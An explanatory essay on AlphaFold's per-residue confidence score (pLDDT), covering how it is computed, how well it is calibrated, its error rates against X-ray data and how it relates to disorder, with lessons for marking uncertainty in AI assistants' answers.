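# What protein confidence scores teach about showing uncertainty in AI assistants

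## Confidence scores for parts of a protein and parts of an answer

A confidence score is a number that estimates how accurate a system's prediction is. AlphaFold 2, a program that DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) published in 2021, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and scores each unit of the protein chain separately. A biologist can therefore see that one stretch of a predicted structure is probably accurate and that the next may not be. In text generated by AI assistants such as Gemini and ChatGPT, a false statement normally looks just like the true ones around it. Designers who want assistants to mark the doubtful parts of an answer have to decide what size of unit to score and what the score should measure. AlphaFold's developers faced the same decisions, and biologists have used the resulting scores since 2021.

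### Proteins and the prediction of their shapes

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Cells use twenty kinds, and a chain can be hundreds or even thousands of units long. Once an amino acid has joined a chain, biochemists call it a residue. The atoms that all residues share form the chain's backbone, and each residue also has a side chain, which differs among the twenty kinds. The chain then folds. Rennie and Oliver (2025) explain in *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* that residues far apart in the sequence can end up next to each other in the fold, and that the folded structure helps biologists explain how an enzyme works or why a mutation causes disease.

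Determining a single protein's structure by experiment takes months to years. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these experiments, holds a little over 200,000 structures, while sequence databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences. Researchers try to close this gap with structure prediction, which computes a protein's fold from its sequence alone.

AlphaFold 2 starts by collecting related sequences from other organisms. Two positions that tend to mutate together during evolution are often in contact in the folded protein, and the network combines many such hints into atomic coordinates. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a biennial blind test in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error, over the best-fitting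 95 percent of residues, of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) then put the predictions in an online database. The first release held over 360,000 structures (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, 2021, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*), and by September 2026 the database offered more than 260 million. Its website has had over 4.5 million users (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*). The site colors each structure by its confidence scores when its page opens.

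### Scoring one residue against the truth

AlphaFold's main confidence score builds on an older measure of accuracy, the local distance difference test, or lDDT. To calculate it, one needs both a predicted structure and an experimental one. In the version that AlphaFold 2 uses, each residue counts as a single point, its alpha carbon, which is an atom of the backbone. The calculation for one residue goes as follows:

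1. In the experimental structure, find every other alpha carbon within 15 Å of the residue's own, and note the distances.
2. Measure the same distances in the predicted structure.
3. Count how many of them differ from the experimental distances by no more than 0.5 Å, then repeat the count with tolerances of 1, 2 and 4 Å.
4. Turn the four counts into fractions, average them, and multiply by 100.

Take a residue with 10 neighbors inside the radius. Suppose the predicted distances are off by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7, 3.1 and 6.0 Å. Three of them fall within the tightest tolerance, six within 1 Å, eight within 2 Å and nine within 4 Å, so that

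lDDT = 100 × (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 4 = 65.

The four tolerances give partial credit. The distance that is off by 3.1 Å is within only the loosest tolerance, so it scores a quarter of a point. The distance that is off by 6.0 Å scores zero, as it would if it were off by 60 Å. A score of 65 is therefore a grade for local geometry, not a 65 percent chance that the residue is in the right place.

Many other measures lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and calculate how far apart the atoms are. This works badly for proteins with several domains, which are parts of the chain that fold independently. If a prediction has two perfect domains but the hinge between them bends at the wrong angle, lining up the first domain puts the second far out of place, so the second scores poorly even though it is accurate. Both domains score high on lDDT because it compares only distances between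 near neighbors. Varadi and colleagues name this as a key motivation for the measure. However, the wrong hinge angle hardly affects the score.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts its own grade

A biologist who uses AlphaFold usually has no experimental structure to compare the prediction with, and so cannot calculate lDDT. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaFold to estimate this score, and the estimate is called the predicted lDDT, or pLDDT.

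During training, the network predicts a structure whose experimental answer is already in the Protein Data Bank, so the true lDDT of every residue in the prediction can be calculated. A small additional network, called a confidence head, takes the main network's final internal description of one residue and estimates the range in which its true lDDT falls. That description is a list of 384 numbers, according to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026). Training then adjusts the network to bring the estimates closer to the true values. If the residue in the example above got an estimate of 80, that would be 15 points too high, and training would lower such estimates. When a user later submits a new protein, the same head runs on the new prediction, with no experimental answer to compare against.

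pLDDT is a prediction made by the same system that predicts the structure. It has the advantage of a clear target, because each residue in the training set has an experimental structure and a fixed formula turns that structure into a number. Jumper and colleagues trained on structures released up to April 2018. They also use the score within the system to select the best of the predictions from five separately trained models.

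The database divides the scale into four bands, which its viewer shows in dark blue, cyan, yellow and orange. The table's interpretations of the two upper bands come from EMBL-EBI's training page *pLDDT*. Its interpretation of the lowest band comes from DeepMind's announcement of the database, *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale* by Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021).

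| pLDDT | Name of the band | Official reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high | Backbone and side chains are typically accurate |
| 70 to 90 | Confident | Backbone is usually correct, some side chains are misplaced |
| 50 to 70 | Low | Low confidence, below the cut-off for a generally correct backbone |
| Below 50 | Very low | Do not interpret, except as a possible sign of disorder |

The score that AlphaFold 2 estimates is based only on alpha carbons, but its link to side chains is empirical. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, set the upper cut-off at 90 because above it about 80 percent of side chains leave the backbone at the correct angle. They also applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins and found that 58 percent of residues scored above 70 and 36 percent above 90.

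"Disorder" in the last row is short for intrinsic disorder. Some stretches of protein have no single stable shape under given conditions, so there is no one structure to predict. EMBL-EBI lists two kinds of reason for a low score: the stretch is disordered, or it has a definite shape but AlphaFold lacks the information to work it out. A pLDDT of 40 does not distinguish between the two. Even a high pLDDT does not measure confidence in how whole domains sit relative to one another, so AlphaFold reports a second measure for that, the predicted aligned error (PAE).

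### Whether a language model could do the same

In the last 2025 episode of Google DeepMind: The Podcast (transcribed on the website Versolexis), the mathematician Hannah Fry discussed hallucinations with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and one of AlphaFold's creators. Hallucinations are false statements that language models produce in the same fluent style as true ones. Fry asked whether Gemini, Google's language model, could give a confidence score the way AlphaFold does.

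Hassabis thought so, and added "I think we need that." He thought better models have more information about what they know but still need training to express their uncertainty as a reasonable answer, because they sometimes answer when they should decline. He also said DeepMind had solved the problem with AlphaFold, though in a much more limited way.

Fry then raised the idea of using a language model's own probabilities as the score. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Hassabis agreed that these probabilities exist but said they leave open the question "how confident are you about this entire fact or this entire statement". He proposed having models use their thinking steps to go back over what they have just written.

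### One answer, cut into tokens, spans and claims

A short example makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose someone asks an assistant why Rosalind Franklin, the chemist whose X-ray work helped to reveal the structure of DNA, did not share the Nobel Prize for that discovery. The assistant answers:

> Rosalind Franklin was born in London in 1920. Raymond Gosling took Photograph 51 in 1952. Watson, Crick and Wilkins received the Nobel Prize in 1962. The committee considered Franklin that year and passed her over.

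Photograph 51 is an X-ray image of DNA, and Gosling was a doctoral student who worked with Franklin. The first three sentences are true, but the fourth is false because Franklin died in 1958, four years before the prize. The fourth is also the only sentence that answers the question, and the accurate dates before it make it more believable.

The smallest unit that could carry a score is the token. "London" might be one token, and a rarer name such as "Gosling" might take two or three. The model already computes a probability for each token, but this measures how strongly it favored that piece of text over others at that point, which can differ widely from how likely the statement is to be true. After "Rosalind Franklin was born in", a model might give 50 percent to "London", 30 percent to "1920", and the rest to other continuations, such as "Notting" for Notting Hill. "London" then looks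 doubtful, although the main alternatives also lead to true sentences. In the answer's last sentence, by contrast, "over" is almost certain after "passed her" because the idiom requires it, but its high probability is not evidence of what the committee did in 1962.

Multiplying the token probabilities together does not help much, because a longer wording lowers the product even when the fact is just as certain. Ten tokens at 90 percent each give a product of 35 percent, while a wordier version of the same fact, with twenty such tokens, gives 12 percent.

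A span is a larger unit, a continuous stretch of text that can have its own mark, such as a colored background. "In 1952" is a span, and so is the whole last sentence. Spans are convenient for display because a screen can only highlight text that is there.

Readers, though, want to know whether a claim is true. A claim is a single statement that someone can check as true or false, and it does not always match a span. The first sentence of the answer contains two claims, one about Franklin's birthplace and one about the year. If the assistant got only the year wrong, it would need to mark only part of the sentence. The last sentence cannot be checked on its own, because "the committee" and "that year" refer back to the previous sentence. The full claim is that the Nobel committee considered Rosalind Franklin for the 1962 prize, but that wording appears nowhere in the answer.

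Granularity is the size of the part of an answer or protein that each confidence score covers. A single score for an answer with three true sentences and one false one could not show the reader that the mistake is about the Nobel committee. AlphaFold's designers had a ready-made unit to score, because a protein is already divided into residues and an experiment can measure each residue's position. With text, someone has to decide where one claim stops and the next begins before scoring can start, whether the score comes from asking the model how sure it is or from comparing several answers to the same question.

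### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are right. For example, of 100 claims that an assistant marks as 80 percent certain, about 80 should be true. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right items above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values.

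Two assistants score the same ten claims, of which eight are true and two are false. The first gives every claim a confidence of 80 percent. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, because 80 percent of the claims are true, but they don't help a reader who has time to check only two claims choose which ones. The second gives each true claim 60 percent and each false claim 50 percent. Its scores are badly calibrated, because all the claims at 60 percent are true and all the claims at 50 percent are false. But its discrimination is perfect, because every true claim scores higher than every false one, so a reader who checks the two lowest-scoring claims catches both errors. Calibration matters more to a reader who must decide whether to trust an answer without checking it.

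Researchers often express discrimination as the area under the curve, or AUC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first assistant above has an AUC of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and the second has an AUC of 1, a perfect ranking. Because lDDT is a continuous score, calculating AUC for protein structures also requires a threshold above which a residue counts as right. *QMEANDisCo* (2019), which presents an earlier method for estimating the quality of predicted structures, sets the threshold at 60 on the 100-point scale.

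Calibration means something slightly different for AlphaFold, because pLDDT predicts an accuracy score, lDDT, rather than the chance of being right. pLDDT is well calibrated if residues with a pLDDT of 80 have an lDDT of about 80 on average. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues checked this on 2.76 million residues from recent experimental structures that were not used in training. In the best linear fit, a pLDDT of 80 corresponds to a true lDDT of 79, and a pLDDT of 40 corresponds to 41. But individual residues scatter widely around that line. The correlation between predicted and true values is 0.73, so pLDDT accounts for roughly half of the variation in true accuracy between residues.

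Suppose an assistant scored the four sentences about Franklin, treating each as one claim, and gave 95 percent to her birth, 70 to Gosling's photograph, 90 to the three prizewinners and 80 to the committee's decision. The false claim, about the committee, ranks below two of the true claims and above the third, so the AUC is two thirds. If the assistant highlighted every claim scored under 75 percent, it would highlight the true claim about Gosling and miss the false one. If the scores were generally too high, a developer could scale them all down, which might well improve calibration. But the order would stay the same, with the false claim still above the true one about Gosling.

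## How accurate the highest scores are, and how far biologists trust them

A pLDDT above 90 is labelled "very high", but biologists still need to know how often a residue with that score is in the wrong place. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) measured this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* by comparing predictions with the results of X-ray experiments.

### Predictions against X-ray data

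In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of a protein, send X-rays through it, and use the way the X-rays scatter to calculate an electron density map, which shows where in the crystal the electrons are concentrated. They then build a model of the protein's atoms that fits the map and deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank. Tests of AlphaFold usually compare its predictions with these deposited models.

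However, a deposited model is partly an interpretation, because the researcher has to judge where a loop or side chain goes when the map is blurred. Some scientists had therefore argued that AlphaFold might be more accurate than the tests suggested, or even more accurate than the deposited models. Researchers can check both models against the map to see which fits the measurements better, since comparing the models only with each other cannot settle the question.

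Terwilliger and colleagues started with 215 protein structures from the six months up to May 2022, well after AlphaFold's training data ended. Crystallographers had solved all of them with a technique they tend to use for difficult cases. The team recalculated each map from the original X-ray data without the deposited model, and kept the 102 structures with the best results. Their procedure began with an AlphaFold prediction and repeatedly rebuilt it to fit the data, so any bias left in the maps should favor AlphaFold.

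A correlation measures how well a structure fits its map, with 1 being a perfect match. The deposited models averaged 0.86 and the AlphaFold predictions 0.56. Where a prediction and a deposited model disagreed, the deposited model usually fit the data much better.

In one protein, the predicted backbone of six consecutive residues ran outside the electron density, although all six had a pLDDT above 90. The deposited model followed the density closely. In another, less clear case, the prediction missed the density at two residues, but the map had a gap there, which suggests that this part of the chain takes more than one shape in the crystal. The prediction could be one of those shapes.

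### Errors in each confidence band

To estimate the error at each level of confidence, the team laid each prediction over the matching deposited model and measured the distance between the two alpha carbons of each residue. The last row of the table gives the same measurement for pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
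|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two experimental structures | n/a | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The error grows with each step down the scale, so on average the bands rank residues correctly. But the top band still contains many large errors. If its errors were ordinary random noise with a median of 0.6 Å, only about one residue in 100,000 would be off by more than 2 Å. The actual figure is one in ten, because most errors are small and a few are very large. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the share of large errors as well as the median.

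Roughly two thirds of the errors larger than 2 Å in this sample are in the highest-confidence band, because that band contains most of the residues. Out of 1,000 residues, about 860 score above 90, and 86 of those are off by more than 2 Å. The other 140 residues add about 44 errors of that size.

These figures also give a rough measure of how well the bands separate right residues from wrong ones. If a residue within 2 Å counts as right, the four bands have an AUC of about 0.62, which is closer to chance (0.5) than to a perfect ranking (1). The exact scores contain more information than the bands, and the AUC would also be higher in a sample with more low-scoring residues, such as the full set of human proteins. Error rates for the lower bands are less certain because the sample has so few residues in them.

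### Why confident residues end up in the wrong place

pLDDT isn't meant to predict some of these errors. The errors in the table are measured after aligning the whole prediction with the whole model, so a slight bend or a wrong hinge angle increases them but hardly affects lDDT.

Terwilliger and colleagues found a lot of this bending. In the parts of predictions that scored above 70, distances were typically off by 0.1 Å between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart, and by 0.7 Å between atoms about 50 Å apart. The team then smoothly bent each prediction toward the deposited model without changing the local details. Across all 215 structures, this reduced the median deviation from 1.0 to 0.4 Å.

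Another part of the error comes from the protein's surroundings in the crystal, which AlphaFold 2 does not take into account. The protein is packed against copies of itself, and it may hold a metal ion or a ligand, a smaller molecule that attaches to a protein. Any of these can change the protein's shape.

The pairs of experimental structures in the last row of the table show roughly how much packing matters. The team compared 926 pairs in which the crystals had the same contents but different packing. Five percent of the alpha carbons differed by more than 2 Å. Top-band predictions differed from the deposited models about twice as much as the paired structures differed from each other, so packing alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The pairs can't be used to estimate the effect of ligands, because both crystals in a pair contain the same ones.

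The team tested side chains separately. They attached each predicted side chain to the backbone of the deposited model, so that bending could not affect the result, and left out residues that touch a neighboring copy in the crystal. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20 percent of side chains were at least 1.5 Å away from the deposited position, including 7 percent of the total that also clearly contradicted the map. For the paired experimental structures, 6 percent were at least that far away, and 2 percent of the total also clearly contradicted the map.

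Biologists often care about particular residues, such as those that carry out a chemical reaction. The publications on the 102 structures name 733 residues, and the predicted side chains of 53 contradicted the map. That is again 7 percent, so the predictions were no more reliable for the residues that biologists had singled out.

### Independent tests of calibration

A score can be well calibrated and still leave errors of this kind. In the original AlphaFold 2 paper, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between pLDDT and measured lDDT. Terwilliger and colleagues describe the score as unbiased, meaning that it is as likely to be too low as too high. DeepMind's own tests had indicated that 7 percent of side chains would point in a clearly wrong direction where pLDDT was above 90, and 30 percent where it was between 70 and 90. For the mix of scores in Terwilliger's sample, those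 rates give about 10 percent, within the 7 to 20 percent that the team measured.

In *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality*, Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin (2024) tested the scores on proteins from CASP15, the 2022 round of the blind prediction contest. They compared each model's overall pLDDT with its measured lDDT and found a correlation of 0.97 across 490 models of single protein chains. They found no sign of overconfidence, and the predicted scores were slightly too low.

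That correlation is much higher than the 0.73 that Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found for individual residues. One likely reason is that a whole-model score averages over many residues, so some overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The Reading models also covered only 26 different proteins. The score is less reliable for judging a single residue than you would expect from the 0.97 correlation.

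Edmunds and colleagues also tested whether ModFOLD9, a separate program that estimates the quality of protein models, could assess AlphaFold's models better than AlphaFold's own scores. Ranking the models by pLDDT matched their measured ranking only about a third of the time, and ModFOLD9 did no better.

For complexes, in which several protein chains fit together, the correlation fell to 0.67 and pLDDT was clearly too high, especially for some of the poorer models. Part of the gap may arise because the measured score for complexes covered all atoms, while pLDDT covers only alpha carbons. An outside program, ModFOLDdock, did rank the models of complexes better than AlphaFold's own scores.

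Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI, 2026) reported a more negative result from a study by its researcher Makhatadze, in which every prediction tool overstated its accuracy. Calibration depends on which predictions are tested, so good calibration for single chains in CASP does not guarantee good calibration elsewhere.

Researchers can correct a badly calibrated score afterward if they have enough predictions with known answers. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, did this for interfaces, the surfaces where protein chains meet. They used isotonic calibration, which converts a raw score into the probability that the interface meets a chosen quality threshold. It does this by fitting a curve, which never falls as the score rises, to how often predictions with each score met the threshold. Like simpler rescaling, it cannot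 correct the order when the raw score ranks a worse prediction above a better one.

### What biologists say and what they do

In a November 2025 MIT Technology Review article, John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development at Google DeepMind, said that scientists trust it neither too much nor too little. Kliment Verba, a molecular biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared AlphaFold to ChatGPT because both can give wrong answers with confidence.

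Verba's comparison fits the one in ten residues scoring above 90 that are still more than 2 Å off. It fits the rest of the scale less well. In Terwilliger's sample, 77 percent of residues scoring below 70 were that far off, but AlphaFold warns its users about residues in that range, while a chatbot normally gives no such warning.

In a survey by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, only 6 percent of structural biologists said they usually or always trusted structure predictions "enough to skip experimental validation". Twenty-nine percent said they never did, and 42 percent said they usually did not. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, a critical essay from a branch of the American Association of University Professors, reports the 6 percent as the share who usually or always trust AlphaFold's results, but the survey question was narrower than that. The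 essay doesn't give the number of respondents.

Skipping the experiment is a demanding test of trust, because a biologist may rely on a prediction to choose which experiment to run and still want to run it. Someone who needs the exact position of a side chain could reasonably answer "never", given the error rates in the top band. The survey does not show whether the same person would trust the general fold.

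Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, analyzed 61,638 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. The number of new structures did not fall after the AlphaFold database opened in July 2021. The average pLDDT of the proteins biologists solved dropped by only about one point, though they might have turned to proteins with low scores if they had treated high scores as a substitute for experiments. However, Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian that found a shift away from very well predicted proteins within narrow protein classes.

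These figures reflect more than how far biologists trust the predictions. Hill and Stein point out that structural biologists may keep doing experiments because they are trained to do them. An experiment can also answer questions that the prediction leaves open, such as what shape a protein takes when attached to a particular drug.

Biologists have found a task where predictions are useful even with some error. In molecular replacement, a common method, crystallographers use a similar structure as a first guess when they turn X-ray data into a model. Before AlphaFold, that first guess had to be an experimental structure of a related protein. Hill and Stein looked at crystal structures solved this way whose depositors had named their first guess. By early 2024, more than half of the structures without a close experimental relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about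 10 percent of the others.

The predictions are usually good enough for this purpose. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review of the system's performance, reports that molecular replacement with AlphaFold predictions worked for 208 of the 215 structures from which Terwilliger and colleagues drew their sample. The crystallographer can then use the X-ray data to find many of the prediction's mistakes, and so does not have to know in advance which confident residues are wrong.

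Outside crystallography, biologists also use predictions to decide what to test. Hill and Stein describe how Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies fertilization in zebrafish, used AlphaFold to investigate how an egg protein called Bouncer recognizes sperm. The predicted structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein, led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that attaches to Bouncer. The team tested this idea with further experiments before publishing it.

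It is harder to tell how carefully biologists in general read the scores. Hill and Stein found that about 2 percent of papers on proteins in 2024 cited one of the main AlphaFold papers, and they suspect that many users leave the citation out. Even when a paper includes the citation, readers can't tell from it whether the researchers looked at the pLDDT of the residues they relied on.

### One error in ten in an assistant's answer

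Suppose an AI assistant marked its most certain claims "very high confidence", and 10 percent of those claims were false. An answer with 20 such claims would contain two false ones on average. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 20 claims were true would be 12 percent.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that a typical error of 1.1 Å hardly affects a comparison between distantly related protein structures, which may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, but could spoil an attempt to work out how a drug attaches. Someone reading an assistant's answer for a general idea of a subject could likewise accept a few wrong details, but a reader who needs one particular fact, such as the dose of a medicine, would face a one in ten chance that it is false.

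Readers with little time might check only the claims without the top mark. Suppose an answer had 100 claims, with the same mix of scores and errors as Terwilliger's sample. The reader would check 14 claims and find about four false ones, about twice as many as in 14 claims picked at random. The 86 claims the reader accepted without checking would include about nine more false ones.

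## Low scores read as disorder or flexibility

The database advises against interpreting the predicted positions of residues with a pLDDT below 50, except as a possible sign of disorder. Many biologists treat low-scoring stretches as disordered, and some have suggested that pLDDT also indicates how much each part of a protein moves. Low scores are a good guide to disorder, although many low-scoring residues have some other explanation. Low scores are a much poorer guide to movement within the folded parts of a protein.

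### Why a residue gets a low score

Some low scores reflect real disorder, which is common in human proteins. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that between 37 and 50 percent of human residues are disordered.

A stretch may also have a definite shape that AlphaFold 2 cannot work out because too few related sequences are available. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

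Other stretches take a definite shape only when attached to a partner, such as another protein. The AlphaFold database was built by predicting each chain without its partners. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues show an example of a chain from a complex. AlphaFold predicted the chain's compact domain well, but the long part that lies against the neighboring chains had low scores, and its predicted shape was wrong apart from some of the helices and strands. In a sample of about 3,000 recent chains, AlphaFold was much less accurate on those that made a large share of their contacts with other proteins.

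### How well low scores pick out disordered residues

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested pLDDT as a predictor of disorder on the Critical Assessment of protein Intrinsic Disorder (CAID), a benchmark for disorder-prediction programs. They reversed the scale so that a low pLDDT counted as a strong prediction of disorder. Across 178,124 residues, the AUC was 0.897, competitive with SPOT-Disorder2, one of the best specialized programs at the time.

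DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 to predict whether a residue would be visible in an experimental structure, and that output did better than pLDDT, with an AUC of 0.921. Parts of a protein that move a lot appear only as a blur in the electron density map, and crystallographers often leave them out of their models, so visibility is closer to disorder than lDDT is. The improvement is modest. Out of 100 random pairs of one disordered and one ordered residue, pLDDT puts about ten in the wrong order and the visibility output about eight.

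Piovesan, Monzon and Tosatto (2022), in *Intrinsic protein disorder and conditional folding in AlphaFoldDB*, also found AlphaFold's models highly competitive on CAID data. Wilson, Choy and Karttunen (2022), in *AlphaFold2*, agreed that the program separates disordered regions well, but found that accuracy depends on the method used to derive the disorder prediction from the structure.

An AUC does not measure the share of low-scoring residues that are disordered, because that share also depends on how common disorder is. The CAID test set counts a residue as ordered only if it appears in an experimental structure, and it leaves out unclassified residues. The residues left out would include many of AlphaFold's failures on proteins with a definite but unknown shape.

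*Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2* (Alderson, Pritišanac and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold2's confidence scores for nearly all human proteins with the output of SPOT-Disorder, a program that predicts disorder from a protein's sequence. The breakdown below applies the paper's percentages to 1,000 typical human residues.

| | Predicted disordered | Predicted ordered |
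|---|---|---|
| pLDDT of 70 or more | 47 | 579 |
| pLDDT below 70 | 281 | 93 |

About three quarters of the low-scoring residues are predicted to be disordered. In *Real-time structure search and structure classification for AlphaFold protein models* (2022), Aderinwale, Bharadwaj and colleagues found much lower shares in 21 species, including humans, using two other disorder predictors. One program classed 44 percent of the residues scoring 70 or less as disordered, and the other classed 31 percent. Aderinwale and colleagues conclude that the rest would be folded in the real protein.

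That conclusion depends on the disorder predictors being right, and their results differ. On the same human proteins, SPOT-Disorder classifies 33 percent of all residues as disordered, while IUPred2A classifies 25 percent. The mix of species also matters, since low-scoring residues make up 7 to 13 percent of the bacterial proteins that Aderinwale and colleagues examined, but 58 percent of those of the slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum*. A low score is good evidence of disorder in a human protein, but the exact odds are uncertain.

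### Whether the score also measures movement

Even a well-folded protein moves, usually more in its loops than in its core. Crystallographers describe this movement by giving each atom a B-factor, which rises as the atom's electron density becomes more spread out. If pLDDT measured flexibility, it would have a strong negative correlation with B-factors.

Carugo (2023), in *pLDDT Values in AlphaFold2 Protein Models Are Unrelated to Globular Protein Local Flexibility*, looked for this correlation between pLDDT and B-factors in 330 high-quality crystal structures of proteins with up to 150 residues, 22 measured at room temperature and 308 at around 100 kelvin (−173 °C). Across all atoms, the correlation within a structure averaged −0.06 at room temperature and −0.07 at the lower temperature. When Carugo kept only the alpha carbons of residues scoring above 70, the averages were −0.07 and −0.11.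 Even at −0.11, pLDDT accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in B-factors. The two quantities are easy to confuse because AlphaFold's files store pLDDT in the field meant for B-factors.

In one of Carugo's proteins, pLDDT and B-factor had a correlation of −0.93 among certain surface atoms. A few of these atoms had a pLDDT of about 60 and high B-factors, while the rest had a pLDDT of about 95 and low B-factors. Among the high-pLDDT atoms alone, the correlation was +0.29. pLDDT separated a loose part of the protein from a firm one, but it did not rank the firm atoms by how much they moved.

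Carugo left out every structure with residues missing from the electron density map. That removed most of the disordered stretches and made this kind of contrast rare, so the result applies to compactly folded proteins in which every residue is visible.

The main evidence on the other side comes from molecular dynamics, a computer simulation of how a protein's atoms move. In several folded proteins, residues with lower pLDDT moved more in the simulation. The disagreement with Carugo is probably due in part to differences in what each method measures. A simulated protein moves freely in water, along with any loose ends and long loops, whereas neighboring copies hold a protein in place in a crystal, and most of Carugo's crystals were very cold. B-factors also depend on things besides movement, such as the resolution of the X-ray data.

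Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures proteins in solution, so it offers an experimental test that doesn't require a crystal. Gavalda-Garcia, Dixit and colleagues (*Gradations in protein dynamics captured by experimental NMR are not well represented*, 2025) found that pLDDT distinguishes ordered from disordered residues but does not reflect the gradations between them. Proteins whose NMR structures varied more tended to have lower scores, but biases in the training data led AlphaFold 2 to predict some flexible regions as rigid.

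The NMR results fit both sets of findings. A drop in pLDDT from 95 to 40 along a chain is reasonable evidence that the chain becomes looser there, but a drop from 95 to 88 is very weak evidence that one residue moves more than another. Researchers still dispute how far the score can rank movement among residues that AlphaFold predicts confidently, and the simulations support this use more than the experiments do.

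### Sorting the low-scoring regions

In *Perspective on structure predictions of disorder*, Bond (2025) writes that biologists tend either to overinterpret low-scoring regions as realistic pictures of the protein or to dismiss them as "spaghetti". In *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that these regions fall into several kinds, which a program can tell apart by examining the predicted structure.

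Their program first checks how tightly each residue with a pLDDT below 70 is packed against the rest of the protein. Over a window of five residues, it counts contacts, which are places where the surfaces of two atoms come within 0.5 Å of each other. It ignores contacts between close neighbors in the chain and contacts inside a single helix or sheet, so a helix that sticks out into empty space does not count as packed. A residue counts as packed with more than 0.6 contacts per non-hydrogen atom, or more than 0.35 if it is in a strand.

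The program then checks for geometric errors, such as impossible bond angles, twisted links between residues, and backbone bends that rarely occur in real proteins. Together, the two checks give four categories.

| Category | Packed | Geometry | How to treat the predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-predictive | Yes | Mostly normal | Possibly close to the real structure |
| Pseudostructure | No | Mostly normal | Ignore them, even where they resemble a helix or strand |
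| Barbed wire | No | Many errors | Ignore them, and suspect disorder |
| Unphysical | Yes | Many errors | Ignore them, since the chain may even pass through itself |

The unphysical category is rare. Barbed wire mostly scores below 50, so a cut-off at 50 removes most of it. Near-predictive residues tend to score higher than barbed wire. Pseudostructure is spread from 20 to 70, so no cut-off can separate it from the other categories.

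A biologist who discards every low-scoring residue would lose useful information in near-predictive regions. For example, AlphaFold 2 gave very low scores to subunit M of eIF3, a group of proteins that helps cells begin making other proteins, yet the prediction closely matches a structure determined by electron microscopy. Williams and colleagues found 551 predictions for human proteins with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but only 35 had an experimental structure covering a significant part of the low-scoring region. The good matches show that an accurate prediction can have a very low score, but there are too few structures to tell how often this happens.

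AlphaFold's alignments of related sequences are about as complete for near-predictive residues as for high-scoring ones, but less complete for pseudostructure and barbed wire. These data cover only about 13 percent of the human sequences, so the pattern is tentative. Williams and colleagues suggest that many near-predictive regions are disordered on their own and fold only under certain conditions, which would also explain why so few experimental structures of them exist.

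### Disordered regions with high scores

In conditional folding, a stretch of protein that is disordered on its own takes a stable shape once it attaches to a partner or the cell modifies it chemically. This can mislead a biologist who assumes that disordered regions always score low.

In the table of 1,000 human residues, 47 are predicted to be disordered but score 70 or more. Across all human proteins, Alderson and colleagues counted about 500,000 such residues, or 14 percent of those predicted to be disordered. The share with high scores was even larger, nearly 30 percent, among human regions that experiments have shown to be disordered, so faulty disorder predictions do not explain the high scores.

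One example is α-synuclein, a protein associated with Parkinson's disease. NMR measurements show that it has almost no stable structure by itself, but AlphaFold 2 predicts a long helix with high confidence. The first 100 or so residues do form a long helix when they attach to a membrane, so the prediction resembles a real state of the protein. However, a user can't learn from the prediction file that this state requires a membrane.

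The prediction for 4E-BP2, a protein that helps to control protein production, is more confusing because it combines parts of two real structures that do not occur together, and so matches neither. When the cell attaches phosphate groups to the protein, part of the chain folds into four strands, which AlphaFold 2 reproduces to within 0.35 Å. But it also predicts helices like those that form when the unmodified protein attaches to its partner eIF4E.

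Running a separate disorder predictor may not catch such cases. Alderson and colleagues tried four predictors on α-synuclein, 4E-BP2 and a third protein of this kind, and for each protein at least two predicted mostly order. A user who cross-checked with one of those two or more programs would have become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

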